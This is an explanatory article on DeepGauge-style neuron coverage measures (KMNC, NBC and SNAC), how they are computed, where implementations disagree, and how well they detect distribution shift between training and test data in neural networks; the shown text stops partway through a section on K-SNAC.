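# Using activation-range coverage to detect distribution shift between training and test data in neural networks

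## Neurons, test sets and distribution shift

Activation-range coverage compares a test set with a neural network's training data using the activations each produces inside the network. The tester runs the training data through the trained network, records the lowest and highest output of every internal unit, and then checks the test set's outputs against these ranges. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced three such measures for software testing. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) measures how much of each range the test set covers, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts how many range ends it goes beyond, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper ends. It is much less clear whether these measures are also evidence on whether the test and training data come from the same source.

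### Neurons and activations

A neural network is a function built from small units called neurons, arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say), the output layer gives the answer, and the hidden layers lie between them. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Every network in the DeepGauge experiments uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

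A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For example, a neuron might have two incoming connections, with weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. If the previous layer supplies 2 and 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the activation is 0.3. If it supplies 1 and 2, the total is 0.5 − 2 + 0.3 = −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0. By their own count, the networks Ma and colleagues studied range from 52 neurons in LeNet-1, which reads digits, to 94,059 in ResNet-50, which classifies photographs. ResNet-50 therefore produces about 94,000 activations for each photograph.

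Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, a little at a time, until the network's answers on a large set of examples are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, so a neuron's activation depends on the input and on nothing else. That is why activations can carry information about data at all. Suppose the neuron above put out values between 0 and 4.1 over the whole training set. The interval from 0 to 4.1 is its training range, and a test image that drives the neuron to 5 produces an out-of-range activation. (No image can drive it below 0, because ReLU has a floor there.)

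### Test sets and the ways they differ

The training procedure adjusts the network's weights using the examples in the training set. Developers hold back a test set to score the finished network. They often create both sets by splitting one dataset at random, in which case the score measures how well the network does on new examples from the same source.

In statistics, two datasets come from the same source if they are drawn from the same probability distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of an input x and a correct answer y is. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, writes the training distribution as p<sub>S</sub>(x, y) and the test distribution as p<sub>T</sub>(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, counts it among the most common problems when a company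 puts a model into production. It comes in several forms, which affect activations quite differently.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The textbook's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the image lacks the fur and lighting of a photograph.

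Distribution shift can also be a change in the proportions of the classes, usually called label shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes it as a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a flu detector is trained on data from a winter clinic where one patient in three has flu, then used in summer, when one in fifty does. Flu patients look the same in both seasons, and so do healthy ones. The overall mix of inputs changes, but no individual patient looks unfamiliar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "label shift" differently, for a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which activations cannot reveal.

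An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never, such as a photograph of a teapot given to the cat-and-dog classifier. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, point out that the last step of such a classifier, called softmax, forces the scores of the known classes to add up to 1. The network therefore cannot answer "I don't know" and has to split the teapot's score between cat and dog. A test set can contain such an input with almost no distribution shift, since one teapot among ten thousand cats hardly changes the distribution. The summer flu clinic's data is badly shifted even though it contains no out-of-distribution inputs.

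Real data often mix these kinds of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) separates two of them by estimating the class proportions in the new data, adjusting for them, and comparing again. If differences remain, the images themselves must have changed.

Activations cannot reveal another kind of shift, concept shift, in which the meaning of the labels changes. For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" overnight while the pictures stay identical. Identical pictures give identical activations, so no measure based on activations alone could detect the change.

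### How a good test score misleads

A test score is an average over the examples in the test set, so it can be correct for that population and still differ from the model's accuracy on another. If the flu detector is right on 99% of healthy patients and 60% of sick ones, it scores 95.1% on a test set where one patient in ten is sick. With the same weights, it scores 79.5% in a clinic where half the patients are sick.

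Changes in the inputs can do worse damage, and Dive into Deep Learning describes two examples. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men had trouble getting samples from healthy older men, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could easily have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other ways unrelated to the disease. It would have scored just as well on a test set drawn from the same samples, which would have had the same flaw. In the second example, developers of a roadside detector for self-driving cars added images from a game engine to their training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had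 learned that texture.

In both of these cases, the test data matched the training data but real-world data did not. A test set that differs from the training data can also make the network look better than it is, if it happens to consist of easy cases. The test score doesn't reveal either problem. Developers would like a separate measure of how the test inputs compare with the training inputs, preferably one that doesn't require correct answers, since labelling new data is expensive. Range coverage meets this requirement because it uses only the inputs and the network.

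### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Software testers have long used a similar measure called code coverage, which is how much of a program a set of tests has run. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test executes, and branch coverage measures whether the tests have taken every way through each "if". Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Some safety standards therefore require code coverage, and the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels. High coverage does not guarantee that the tests will find every bug, as Ma and colleagues note, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault.

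Code coverage is useless when applied directly to a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short stretch of multiplying and adding, and practically all of it executes whatever the input is. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems they examined. Differences in behaviour between networks come from their weights, which code coverage does not measure.

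So Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead of statements. They fix a threshold, such as 0, and call a neuron activated if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input in the test set. Neuron coverage is the number of activated neurons divided by the total number of neurons. (Their printed formula has a "for all inputs" sign, but their wording and algorithm both count a neuron once any input has activated it.) In their worked example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so the coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. On the real systems, the single inputs that had covered 100% of the code activated less than 10% of the neurons.

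DeepXplore searches for errors in neural networks by altering images step by step to activate neurons that have been inactive, while also making several networks with the same job disagree. It found a steering network that correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when given a slightly darker version of the same image. The inputs it generated averaged 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs.

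### A range for each neuron

A year later, Ma and colleagues tested neuron coverage on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. They compared ordinary test images with adversarial ones at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage was almost the same for both groups in every setting, although the network handled the ordinary images correctly and the adversarial ones incorrectly. They attributed this to two features of the measure.

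One problem is that all neurons share a threshold, although they differ widely in the values they usually produce. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron that never outputs more than 0.1 is always uncovered, and a neuron whose output always lies between 2 and 9 is covered after the first image. Neither result depends on which inputs the test set contains.

The other is a scaling step that neuron coverage performs before applying the threshold. For each input, it rescales the outputs of each layer so that the layer's minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1. Suppose one image produces the outputs 0, 1 and 4 in a layer of three neurons, and another produces 0, 10 and 40. Both become 0, 0.25 and 1 after scaling, so the tenfold difference in strength is lost. Ma and colleagues objected that a scaled value of 0.3 therefore means different things for different inputs, and that the relative size of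 activations across inputs should be kept. The loss is even more serious for detecting unfamiliar data, because an unusually strong response might be one of the few signs that an input is unfamiliar.

Their remedy was to set a separate range for each neuron, based on the training data. Ideally, one would know the full distribution of each neuron's activations, meaning how often it outputs each value. Ma and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for networks of practical size, so they kept only the lowest and highest activation over the training set. They call the interval between these two values the neuron's "major function region" and everything outside it the "corner-case region". KMNC divides the interval into k equal sections and measures how many of them the test set reaches, while NBC and SNAC measure coverage of the corner-case region. The two end points don't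 show how activations are distributed between them, so a value that the neuron produced once in 60,000 images counts the same as one it produces all the time.

### Thoroughness and likeness

Using these measures to detect shift depends on an idea in DeepGauge. Ma and colleagues write that if test inputs follow a distribution similar to that of the training data, a neuron's output should rarely fall outside its training range. This sounds nearly self-evident, since the range covers every activation that the training data produced. A test set whose activations often fall outside the range would then be a possible sign of shift.

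Using that idea to judge a test set can go wrong in two ways. First, inputs similar to the training data should produce few out-of-range activations, but a test set that produces few of them isn't necessarily similar to the training data. The cartoon cats, for example, might stay inside every range. Second, "rarely" describes one input at a time, whereas NBC and SNAC count a range end as covered if any input in the test set passes it. An out-of-range activation that is rare for one image may be quite likely to occur at least once in ten thousand images.

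Ma and colleagues proposed the measures to assess how thoroughly a test set exercises a network, not to detect shift. For that purpose, high values on all three are desirable, because they mean the tests have filled the ranges and reached the corner cases, where defects may hide. When coverage rose after they added adversarial images to the ordinary test images, they took this as a sign of better testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers in this line of work, describes the same purpose, along with the use of coverage to steer the search for new test inputs.

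When NBC and SNAC are used to detect shift, a high value is the warning. Low values suggest that the test data resemble the training data, though a tester would call them a gap in the tests. A high KMNC value is what a tester wants and also suggests resemblance to the training data, but that resemblance is not always desirable. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) asks whether a test set with high neuron coverage might merely share the training set's biases, and the blood samples from the students are a case where it would.

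The usefulness of coverage for its original purpose, finding errors, is also in doubt. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of coverage measures on language models and found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The extra coverage came largely from the inputs being new, whether or not the network got them wrong. This is discouraging for finding errors but mildly encouraging for detecting shift, where the aim is to find novel inputs. However, the result doesn't show how novel inputs must be to change coverage noticeably.

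Rossolini and colleagues wanted to catch unusual inputs while a network is running. They wrote that coverage techniques made for testing cannot detect unsafe inputs "even if applied online". They kept the comparison with recorded activations, but their new methods score each input separately against the activations recorded on trusted examples.

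## How the three coverage measures are computed

KMNC, NBC and SNAC need the same preparation, and one run of the test set is enough for all three. The tester needs a trained network, a profiling set of n inputs (usually the training set), a test set of m inputs, and a whole number k, which is how many sections to cut each neuron's range into. Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000. The computation goes like this:

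1. Run every profiling input through the network. For each neuron, keep the lowest activation seen so far (its low) and the highest (its high). After the last input, these two numbers are the ends of the neuron's training range.
2. Cut each training range into k sections of equal width, which is (high − low) / k.
3. Run every test input through the network and compare each activation with that neuron's low and high.
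4. If the activation lies inside the range, mark the section it lands in. If it is above the high, mark the neuron's upper end as passed. If it is below the low, mark the lower end as passed.
5. Count the marks and divide by the number of marks that were possible.

Each mark starts as "no" and can change to "yes" only once. The *Neuron Coverage* documentation for dnn-tip, a research library, describes the stored result as a list of true and false values, one for each part of the network that a test could cover.

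In step 4, the program subtracts the low from the activation, divides by the section width and rounds down, so it doesn't have to search through the k sections. The result is the section's position, counting from 0. A negative result means that the activation is below the range, and a result of k or more means that it is above.

### The formulas

Every neuron has k sections and two range ends, so the three scores are:

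KMNC = sections reached / (k × neurons)

NBC = (upper ends passed + lower ends passed) / (2 × neurons)

SNAC = upper ends passed / neurons

All three measures range from 0 to 1, and papers often report them as percentages. KMNC counts only activations inside the training range, as *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) notes in its definition, and NBC and SNAC count only activations outside it. A single activation can therefore newly cover either one section or one end of the range, but not both.

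### A worked example

Take a network with three neurons, a test set of four inputs and k = 4.

| Neuron | Training range | Section width | Test activations | Sections reached | Ends passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.2, 4.6 | 1st, 2nd, 4th | upper |
| B | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.9 | 1st, 4th | none |
| C | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −1.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 2nd, 3rd, 4th | lower |

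For neuron A, the activation 3.2 gives 3.2 / 1 = 3.2, which rounds down to 3, the fourth section counting from 0. The activation 4.6 rounds down to 4, which equals k, so it is out of range. For neuron C, the activation −0.1 gives (−0.1 + 1) / 0.5 = 1.8, which rounds down to 1, the second section.

The test set reaches 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of the 12 sections, so KMNC is 8/12, or about 0.67. It goes beyond two of the six range ends (A's upper end and C's lower end), so NBC is 2/6. SNAC counts only the upper ends, so it is 1/3.

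### Where implementations disagree

Neuron B's first activation is 0, exactly its recorded low. Ma and colleagues count only values strictly beyond either end as outside the range, so this activation counts towards the first section and doesn't affect NBC. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on choosing which test inputs to label first, instead includes the low and the high themselves in the regions outside the range. Taken literally, this would count a ReLU neuron with a low of 0 as falling below its range whenever it is switched off, which happens constantly. The paper reports an NBC of only 8% for the digit classifier LeNet-5, so its code presumably used the strict rule.

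An early version of the testing code for Huawei's MindSpore framework, *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, counts an activation equal to a neuron's high as above the range. Using the profiling set as its own test set can reveal this problem. NBC and SNAC must then be exactly 0 under the strict definition, but the early MindSpore code can give values well above 0 because each neuron's high is the activation of some profiling input.

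A larger disagreement concerns what NBC divides by. The later version of MindSpore's code gives Ma and colleagues' formula in its description, but the program counts a neuron once if its activation passes either end of its range, then divides by the number of neurons. The worked example would then give 2/3 instead of 2/6. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) also defines NBC this way.

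Published numbers sometimes reveal which formula produced them. Under the second formula every neuron that counts for SNAC also counts for NBC, so NBC can never be lower than SNAC. If a paper reports an NBC below its SNAC, it must have divided by twice the number of neurons. (An NBC above SNAC is possible under both formulas, and settles nothing.)

### The ceiling on KMNC

Each test input gives one activation per neuron, which falls in at most one of that neuron's k sections. So m inputs reach at most m sections per neuron, and KMNC cannot exceed m/k. This limit is below 100% when m is smaller than k. The usage example in MindSpore's later code has 8 test images and 100 sections, so its KMNC cannot exceed 8%, whatever the images are.

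In their larger experiments, Ma and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 photographs with k = 10,000, so the highest possible score was 50%. VGG-19 scored 13.5% and ResNet-50 scored 22.8%. A reader who assumed the maximum was 100% would think the test sets were much poorer than they were.

A single input can have a KMNC of at most 1/k, and Feng and colleagues note that almost every input scores exactly that. KMNC therefore gives almost no information about individual inputs.

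*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that also counts how many inputs land in each section. With 800 digit images and k = 1,000, the average was 0.80 inputs per section, matching m/k, whether the images all showed the same digit or included all ten. The busiest section received 16 inputs in the one-digit set and about 11 in the ten-digit set. KMNC was higher for the ten-digit set because fewer of its inputs landed in sections that others had already reached.

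The choice of k also changes the score when m is large. On the standard 10,000 digit images, Usman and colleagues measured a KMNC of 90.7% for LeNet-5 with k = 10 and 59.1% with k = 1,000. Dividing every section into equal smaller ones can never raise KMNC, because a test set that misses a section misses all of its pieces, and one that reaches a section may reach only some of them. A KMNC value therefore means very little without its k and m.

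NBC and SNAC have no such ceiling. A single sufficiently unusual input could push every neuron above its upper bound and bring SNAC to 100%. It could bring NBC only to 50%, because an activation can't be both above the upper bound and below the lower bound.

### What yes-or-no marks leave out

Three of neuron B's four activations land in its first section, and the section gets one mark, as it would for one activation or a million. If a test set puts 99.9% of a neuron's activations in one section and 0.1% in another, KMNC gives it the same score as a test set that splits them evenly between the two. This matters for detecting shift because many shifts, like the one at the summer flu clinic, change how often each activation value occurs, not which values are possible.

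NBC and SNAC also discard how many inputs pass each end of a neuron's range. They give an end one mark whether one input passes it or 69 do. Usman and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary digit images, replaced 100 of them with adversarial ones, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The range end that the most inputs passed had an average of 0.8 inputs beyond it before the replacement and 69.2 afterwards. The NBC and SNAC scores don't reflect this increase, which was the most striking change in the data.

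The scores can also depend on very few inputs. Feng and colleagues looked for small groups of test images that score as high as the full set of 10,000. For LeNet-5, 38 images were enough to reach the full NBC of 8%, and 35 were enough for the full SNAC of 14%. The network has 258 neurons by their count, so 14% is about 36 neurons, or roughly one per image. KMNC required far more images: at k = 1,000, their procedure needed 8,814 to reach the full score of 63%.

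The measures also treat each neuron separately, so they miss new combinations of familiar values. Suppose that two neurons are never both strongly active on the training data, and a test input activates both. If each activation is inside its own range and other test inputs have already reached the sections they fall in, none of the three measures changes. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, make this one of their main objections to measures that look at single neurons. They propose replacing them with neural coverage, which uses the variances and covariances of the activations in each layer.

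### Adding inputs never lowers a score

A new test input can change a mark from "no" to "yes" but never the reverse, so if test set Y contains everything in test set X, Y scores at least as high as X on all three measures. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, and a tester can process a large test set in batches and merge the marks at the end.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding inputs should never lower a coverage score and that the order of the inputs should not affect it. They show that neural coverage lacks these properties. For example, activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding inputs at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues tried to fix this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends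 on the order of the inputs. Measures built from yes-or-no marks avoid both problems by design.

Coverage can only go up as inputs are added, which is useful in testing but a problem for detecting shift, because larger test sets will tend to score higher whether or not the data has shifted. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to their test sets, they doubled the number of inputs. The combined set could not have scored lower than the original, whatever images they added, so the rise in coverage is weak evidence about adversarial images. The size of the rise is more informative, but only when compared with the rise that the same number of ordinary images would have produced.

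### Lower ends and the ReLU floor

Papers usually report NBC and SNAC without saying how many lower ends the test set passed. The formulas make it easy to recover. Doubling NBC gives the share of neurons passed from above plus the share passed from below, and the first of these is SNAC. So:

share of lower ends passed = 2 × NBC − SNAC

In the worked example this is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is neuron C. (The identity holds only for Ma and colleagues' version of NBC.)

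ReLU outputs cannot go below 0, so the share of ReLU neurons that fall below their recorded low is often zero. If at least one profiling input switched a neuron off, the neuron's recorded low is 0 and no input can produce a lower value. If this is true of every neuron in a network, NBC is exactly half of SNAC, so it cannot exceed 50% and adds no information to SNAC.

Here is the calculation for the unaltered test data in several published experiments, in percent:

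| Network | Experiment | NBC | SNAC | Lower ends passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | Usman and colleagues | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0 |
| VGG-19 | Ma and colleagues | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| LeNet-5 | Ma and colleagues | 8.6 | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Ma and colleagues | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| LeNet-4 | Ma and colleagues | 9.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| LeNet-1 | Ma and colleagues | 43.3 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama-2 | Ren and colleagues | 45.0 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

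In most of the image classifiers, fewer neurons went below their recorded range than above it on the test set, and in Usman and colleagues' LeNet-5 none went below. The exception is LeNet-1, where 25 of the 52 neurons went below their range. Those 25 must either lack a ReLU or have a recorded low above 0. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that testers often treat a whole grid of ReLU outputs as one neuron and record its average, as MindSpore's later code does, and an average is 0 only if every output in the grid is 0.

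The two LeNet-5 rows differ more than tenfold, although both experiments used 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the same digits, so the results evidently depend heavily on how the network was trained and how the range was recorded. In Llama-2, a language model, most of the values that Ren and colleagues count as neurons can be negative as well as positive, so test values fell below the recorded ranges about as often as they rose above them.

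In a ReLU network, activations cannot fall below 0, so NBC and SNAC mostly detect unusually strong activations. If the test images are so faint that many neurons barely respond, the neurons' activations drop towards 0 but stay inside the training range, and so count towards neither measure.

### Memory and computing time

Ren and colleagues worked out how the cost of each measure grows. In the terms used here, with n profiling inputs and m test inputs, their figures are:

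| Measure | Values to store | Work on the profiling set | Work on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMNC | (2 + k) × neurons | n × neurons | m × k × neurons |
| NBC | 3 × neurons | n × neurons | m × 2 × neurons |
| SNAC | 3 × neurons | n × neurons | m × neurons |

These growth rates leave out constant factors. NBC stores four values per neuron (the low, the high and a mark for each end), while SNAC could use two. The only difference that matters in practice is the factor k in KMNC's memory use. For ResNet-50, which has 94,059 neurons, NBC needs fewer than 400,000 stored values. KMNC needs about 94 million at k = 1,000 and 941 million at k = 10,000, though all but two per neuron are yes-or-no marks that each take very little space.

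KMNC's computing time includes a factor of k if the program checks the sections one by one. The program can avoid this by subtracting the neuron's lower bound from its activation, dividing by the section width and rounding down, which finds the right section in time that doesn't depend on k.

Every measure also requires running the network, which takes the same amount of compute for each. The profiling run is usually larger than the test run. With ImageNet's 1.4 million training images, ResNet-50 produces about 132 billion activations to compare with the stored lows and highs. The tester has to profile each network only once, however many test sets follow.

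The way the code is written can affect running time more than the choice of measure. Yuan and colleagues found that most published implementations processed activations in loops, and that computing coverage this way took over 80% of testing time. Rewriting the calculation as operations on whole matrices made it more than 100 times faster. With this change, the measures that need a small, fixed amount of computation per input, including these three, took several minutes per test set on ImageNet. A measure that compares each test input with the stored activations of every training input took over 12 hours.

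## How the training range is recorded, and what changes it

All three measures compare test activations with the lows and highs recorded during profiling, so anything that changes those values changes the scores, sometimes by a lot. On the same images, Ma and colleagues got a SNAC of 38.5% for LeNet-1 and Usman and colleagues got 0.87%, an even larger gap than the more than tenfold difference between their LeNet-5 scores. Part of the gap may come from the weights, since the two teams probably used separately trained copies of the network, and the rest may come from how each team recorded the ranges.

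### Which inputs to profile

Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, can profile the whole training set or a smaller number of inputs that the tester chooses.

Profiling on a sample of the training set can narrow the recorded ranges but not widen them, because every activation in the sample also occurs in the full set. For a given test set, NBC and SNAC are therefore at least as high with a sample as with the full training set, and usually higher. KMNC can be higher or lower, because the program divides the narrower range into new sections.

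A sample can also miss rare cases. Suppose 1% of a driving system's training images show snow. A random sample of 100 images has about a 37% chance of containing no snow (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The recorded highs for neurons that respond strongly only to snow will then be too low, and the first snowy test image may exceed them, even though the network trained on thousands of such images.

The profiling run and the test run also have to prepare their inputs in the same way. If one run scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and the other leaves them between 0 and 255, the scores are meaningless. Small programming details matter too. The early MindSpore code reads inputs in batches of 32 and drops any that don't fill a batch. With 10,000 profiling images it uses 9,984, which is harmless. With a test set of 20 images and the default settings, it reads none of them, so all three scores are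 0.

### Which layers to include

The measures give every neuron equal weight, so the layers with the most neurons affect the score most. The early MindSpore code uses only the network's final output. Its usage example has ten output neurons, one per digit, so each neuron that exceeds its training maximum adds ten percentage points to SNAC.

In the later MindSpore code, the tester marks the layers to include. The example marks five layers of a digit classifier: two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 channels (a channel is the grid of outputs that one small filter produces as it slides over the image) and three ordinary layers with 120, 84 and 10 neurons. Counting each channel as one neuron gives 236 neurons, of which 214 are in the last three layers. Counting every grid position separately gives 6,518, of which 97% are in the two convolutional layers. The counting method therefore changes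 which layers dominate the score. Early layers tend to respond to local features such as edges and later ones to whole shapes, so the counting method also affects which shifts the score can detect.

Layer choice explains at most part of the LeNet-1 disagreement. Ma and colleagues count 52, 148 and 268 neurons in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, while Usman and colleagues' percentages for plain neuron coverage are consistent with 42, 138 and 258. The ten extra neurons in each network could be one more layer with a value per digit, probably the softmax step after the last layer. But 38.5% of the 52 neurons in Ma and colleagues' LeNet-1, or 20 neurons, exceeded their training maximum, so at least ten of those must be in other layers.

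### Before or after the activation function

Ma and colleagues use a neuron's output after ReLU. A tester can also record the value that goes into ReLU, called the pre-activation. If a neuron's pre-activations run from −5 to 3 over the profiling set, its training range is −5 to 3 before ReLU and 0 to 3 after it.

SNAC barely changes whether the range is recorded before or after ReLU, because ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. It can differ only for neurons that output 0 throughout profiling. If such a neuron's highest value before ReLU was −0.5, a test value of −0.2 exceeds that maximum. After ReLU, both values are 0, so the test value no longer exceeds the maximum.

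NBC changes much more. A test total of −6 is below the training range, but ReLU turns it into 0, which is not below the range of outputs. Recording totals therefore lets NBC detect values below the training range in a ReLU network, and it could pick up the faint images that the output-based version misses. KMNC also benefits from recording totals. If 60% of the neuron's totals are negative, ReLU puts them all in the first section, whereas before ReLU they spread over the five-eighths of the range below 0.

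The drawback of recording the range before ReLU is that later layers receive 0 whether the total was −2 or −6. A total below the training minimum can therefore be evidence that the data differ without affecting the network's answer. That is acceptable for detecting shift, but less so for predicting errors.

### One number per channel, one number per text

The later MindSpore code averages each channel over all its positions, which hides local responses. In a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 positions, a response of 40 at a single position adds only 0.05 to the average, so a small unfamiliar object in one corner may leave the channel well inside its range. Changes that affect the whole picture, such as brightness, move the average much more. Taking the largest value in the grid instead would make the measure more sensitive to local responses and less sensitive to changes across the whole picture.

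Language models raise the same problem with text. Most of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. A transformer has no single obvious list of neurons, so Ren and colleagues had to choose one. They record four sets of values in each block:

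- the outputs of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), placed side by side
- the attention module's final output, which is a weighted mixture of those
- the feed-forward module's intermediate values, just after its activation function
- the feed-forward module's final output

The recorded activations leave out the queries, keys and values, which attention uses to work out how much each token should draw on the others. Of the four recorded sets, only the intermediate feed-forward values come straight from an activation function. The other three supply the negative values that took test inputs below the lower ends of many training ranges in Llama-2.

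Ren and colleagues then average each of these values over all the tokens in the input, by analogy with averaging a channel over an image. They cut texts off at 128 tokens, or at 256 for the dataset with the longest texts. In a text of 128 tokens, one unusual token has a weight of 1/128 in the average. Text length probably matters too, although they didn't test this. Averages over ten tokens vary more than averages over a hundred, so short texts should set many of the minimums and maximums. A test set with more short texts might therefore exceed more of these limits, even if the writing is otherwise similar.

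### One extreme profiling input

A neuron's highest recorded activation comes from a single input (or a tie), however many inputs the tester profiles. The earlier neuron outputs values between 0 and 4.1 over the training set. Adding one damaged image that drives it to 9 would widen its training range to 0 to 9.

A test image that drives the neuron to 5 was out of range before and is now in range. For KMNC with k = 1,000, each section is now 0.009 wide, and 544 of the sections lie entirely above 4.1, where only the damaged training image has landed. An ordinary test set can reach at most 456 sections, or about 46%. So one damaged image lowers both SNAC and KMNC, though the test set hasn't changed. Someone looking for shift would read the lower SNAC as a sign that the test data are closer to the training data, and the lower KMNC as a sign that they are further away.

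Ma and colleagues list the quality of the training data as a threat to the validity of their results, and they used well-known public datasets to reduce that threat.

Someone could also move the score deliberately by making barely visible changes to a few images. *K-SNAC* (Woo, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the training image that set a neuron's high and changing its pixels slightly in whichever direction raises that neuron's activation, so that the altered image goes past the high. The paper says that adding such images to the training set would raise SNAC. This seems backwards, because adding them to the profiling set would raise the high and lower SNAC, while adding them to the test set would raise SNAC.

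### Widening the range

Ma and colleagues also tried moving both ends of each range outwards, by 0.5 or 1 standard deviation of that neuron's profiling activations. (The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely values spread around their average.) They did this to see how the scores would respond, not to deal with outliers. Here are the results for the unaltered test sets, in percent:

| Network | SNAC | SNAC, 0.5σ wider | SNAC, 1σ wider | NBC | NBC, 0.5σ wider | NBC, 1σ wider |
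| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 17.3 | 43.3 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| LeNet-4 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 | 14.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| VGG-19 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

In LeNet-4, 20 neurons exceed their training maximum on the test images, but only 2 do when that maximum is raised by half a standard deviation. Most of the 20 therefore exceeded it by a small margin, as one would expect if the test images came from the same source and a few happened to be slightly more extreme than any training image.

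With wider ranges, NBC is half of SNAC, up to rounding, in LeNet-4, LeNet-5 and VGG-19. The test images therefore push no neuron below the lower end of its range, and NBC counts only activations above the upper end. The likely reason is that widening subtracts half a standard deviation from the lower end, which often moves it from slightly above 0 to below 0, the minimum output of a ReLU.

Nine of LeNet-1's 52 neurons still exceed an upper bound set one standard deviation above their highest activation on the 60,000 training images. Chance is a poor explanation for this. A mismatch between the profiling run and the test run would produce this pattern, but an oddity of the network might too. Ma and colleagues attribute LeNet-1's unusual results to its simplicity.

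Widening the recorded range made some altered images stand out more. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images made with BIM to ResNet-50's test set, SNAC rose to 2.8 times its original value with the recorded highs as upper limits, and to 4.7 times with the limits set 1σ higher. Because the added images doubled the size of the test set, only the difference between these ratios is informative. With images made by another method, CW, SNAC on VGG-19 rose by 0.1 percentage points at both settings.

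Widening the recorded range helps when the profiling set lacked sufficiently extreme inputs, but it makes the error worse when the set contained a damaged image. If that image raised the recorded maximum from 4.1 to 9, widening raises it further.

The early MindSpore code can widen each neuron's range by moving both ends outward by a multiple of the neuron's standard deviation. The tester chooses the multiple, which defaults to 0. Unlike Ma and colleagues, who widened the range only for NBC and SNAC, the code also recuts the KMNC sections over the wider range. For example, if a ReLU neuron has a range of 0 to 4 and a standard deviation of 1, widening by 1σ gives a range of −1 to 5. A sixth of the sections are then below 0, which no input can reach, and another sixth are above every training activation, so a test set that stays within the original range can't cover more than two-thirds of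 them.

The program also permanently changes the stored ends of the ranges. Each time the tester scores another test set with the same profile and a setting above 0, the ranges widen again and the marks from the previous test set remain. The scores of test sets run one after another this way aren't comparable. A later release of MindSpore dropped the setting and uses the plain lowest and highest values.

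### Replacing the highest value with an average

K-SNAC, Woo and colleagues' alternative, deals with outliers directly. It replaces a neuron's high with

threshold = mean + k × standard deviation

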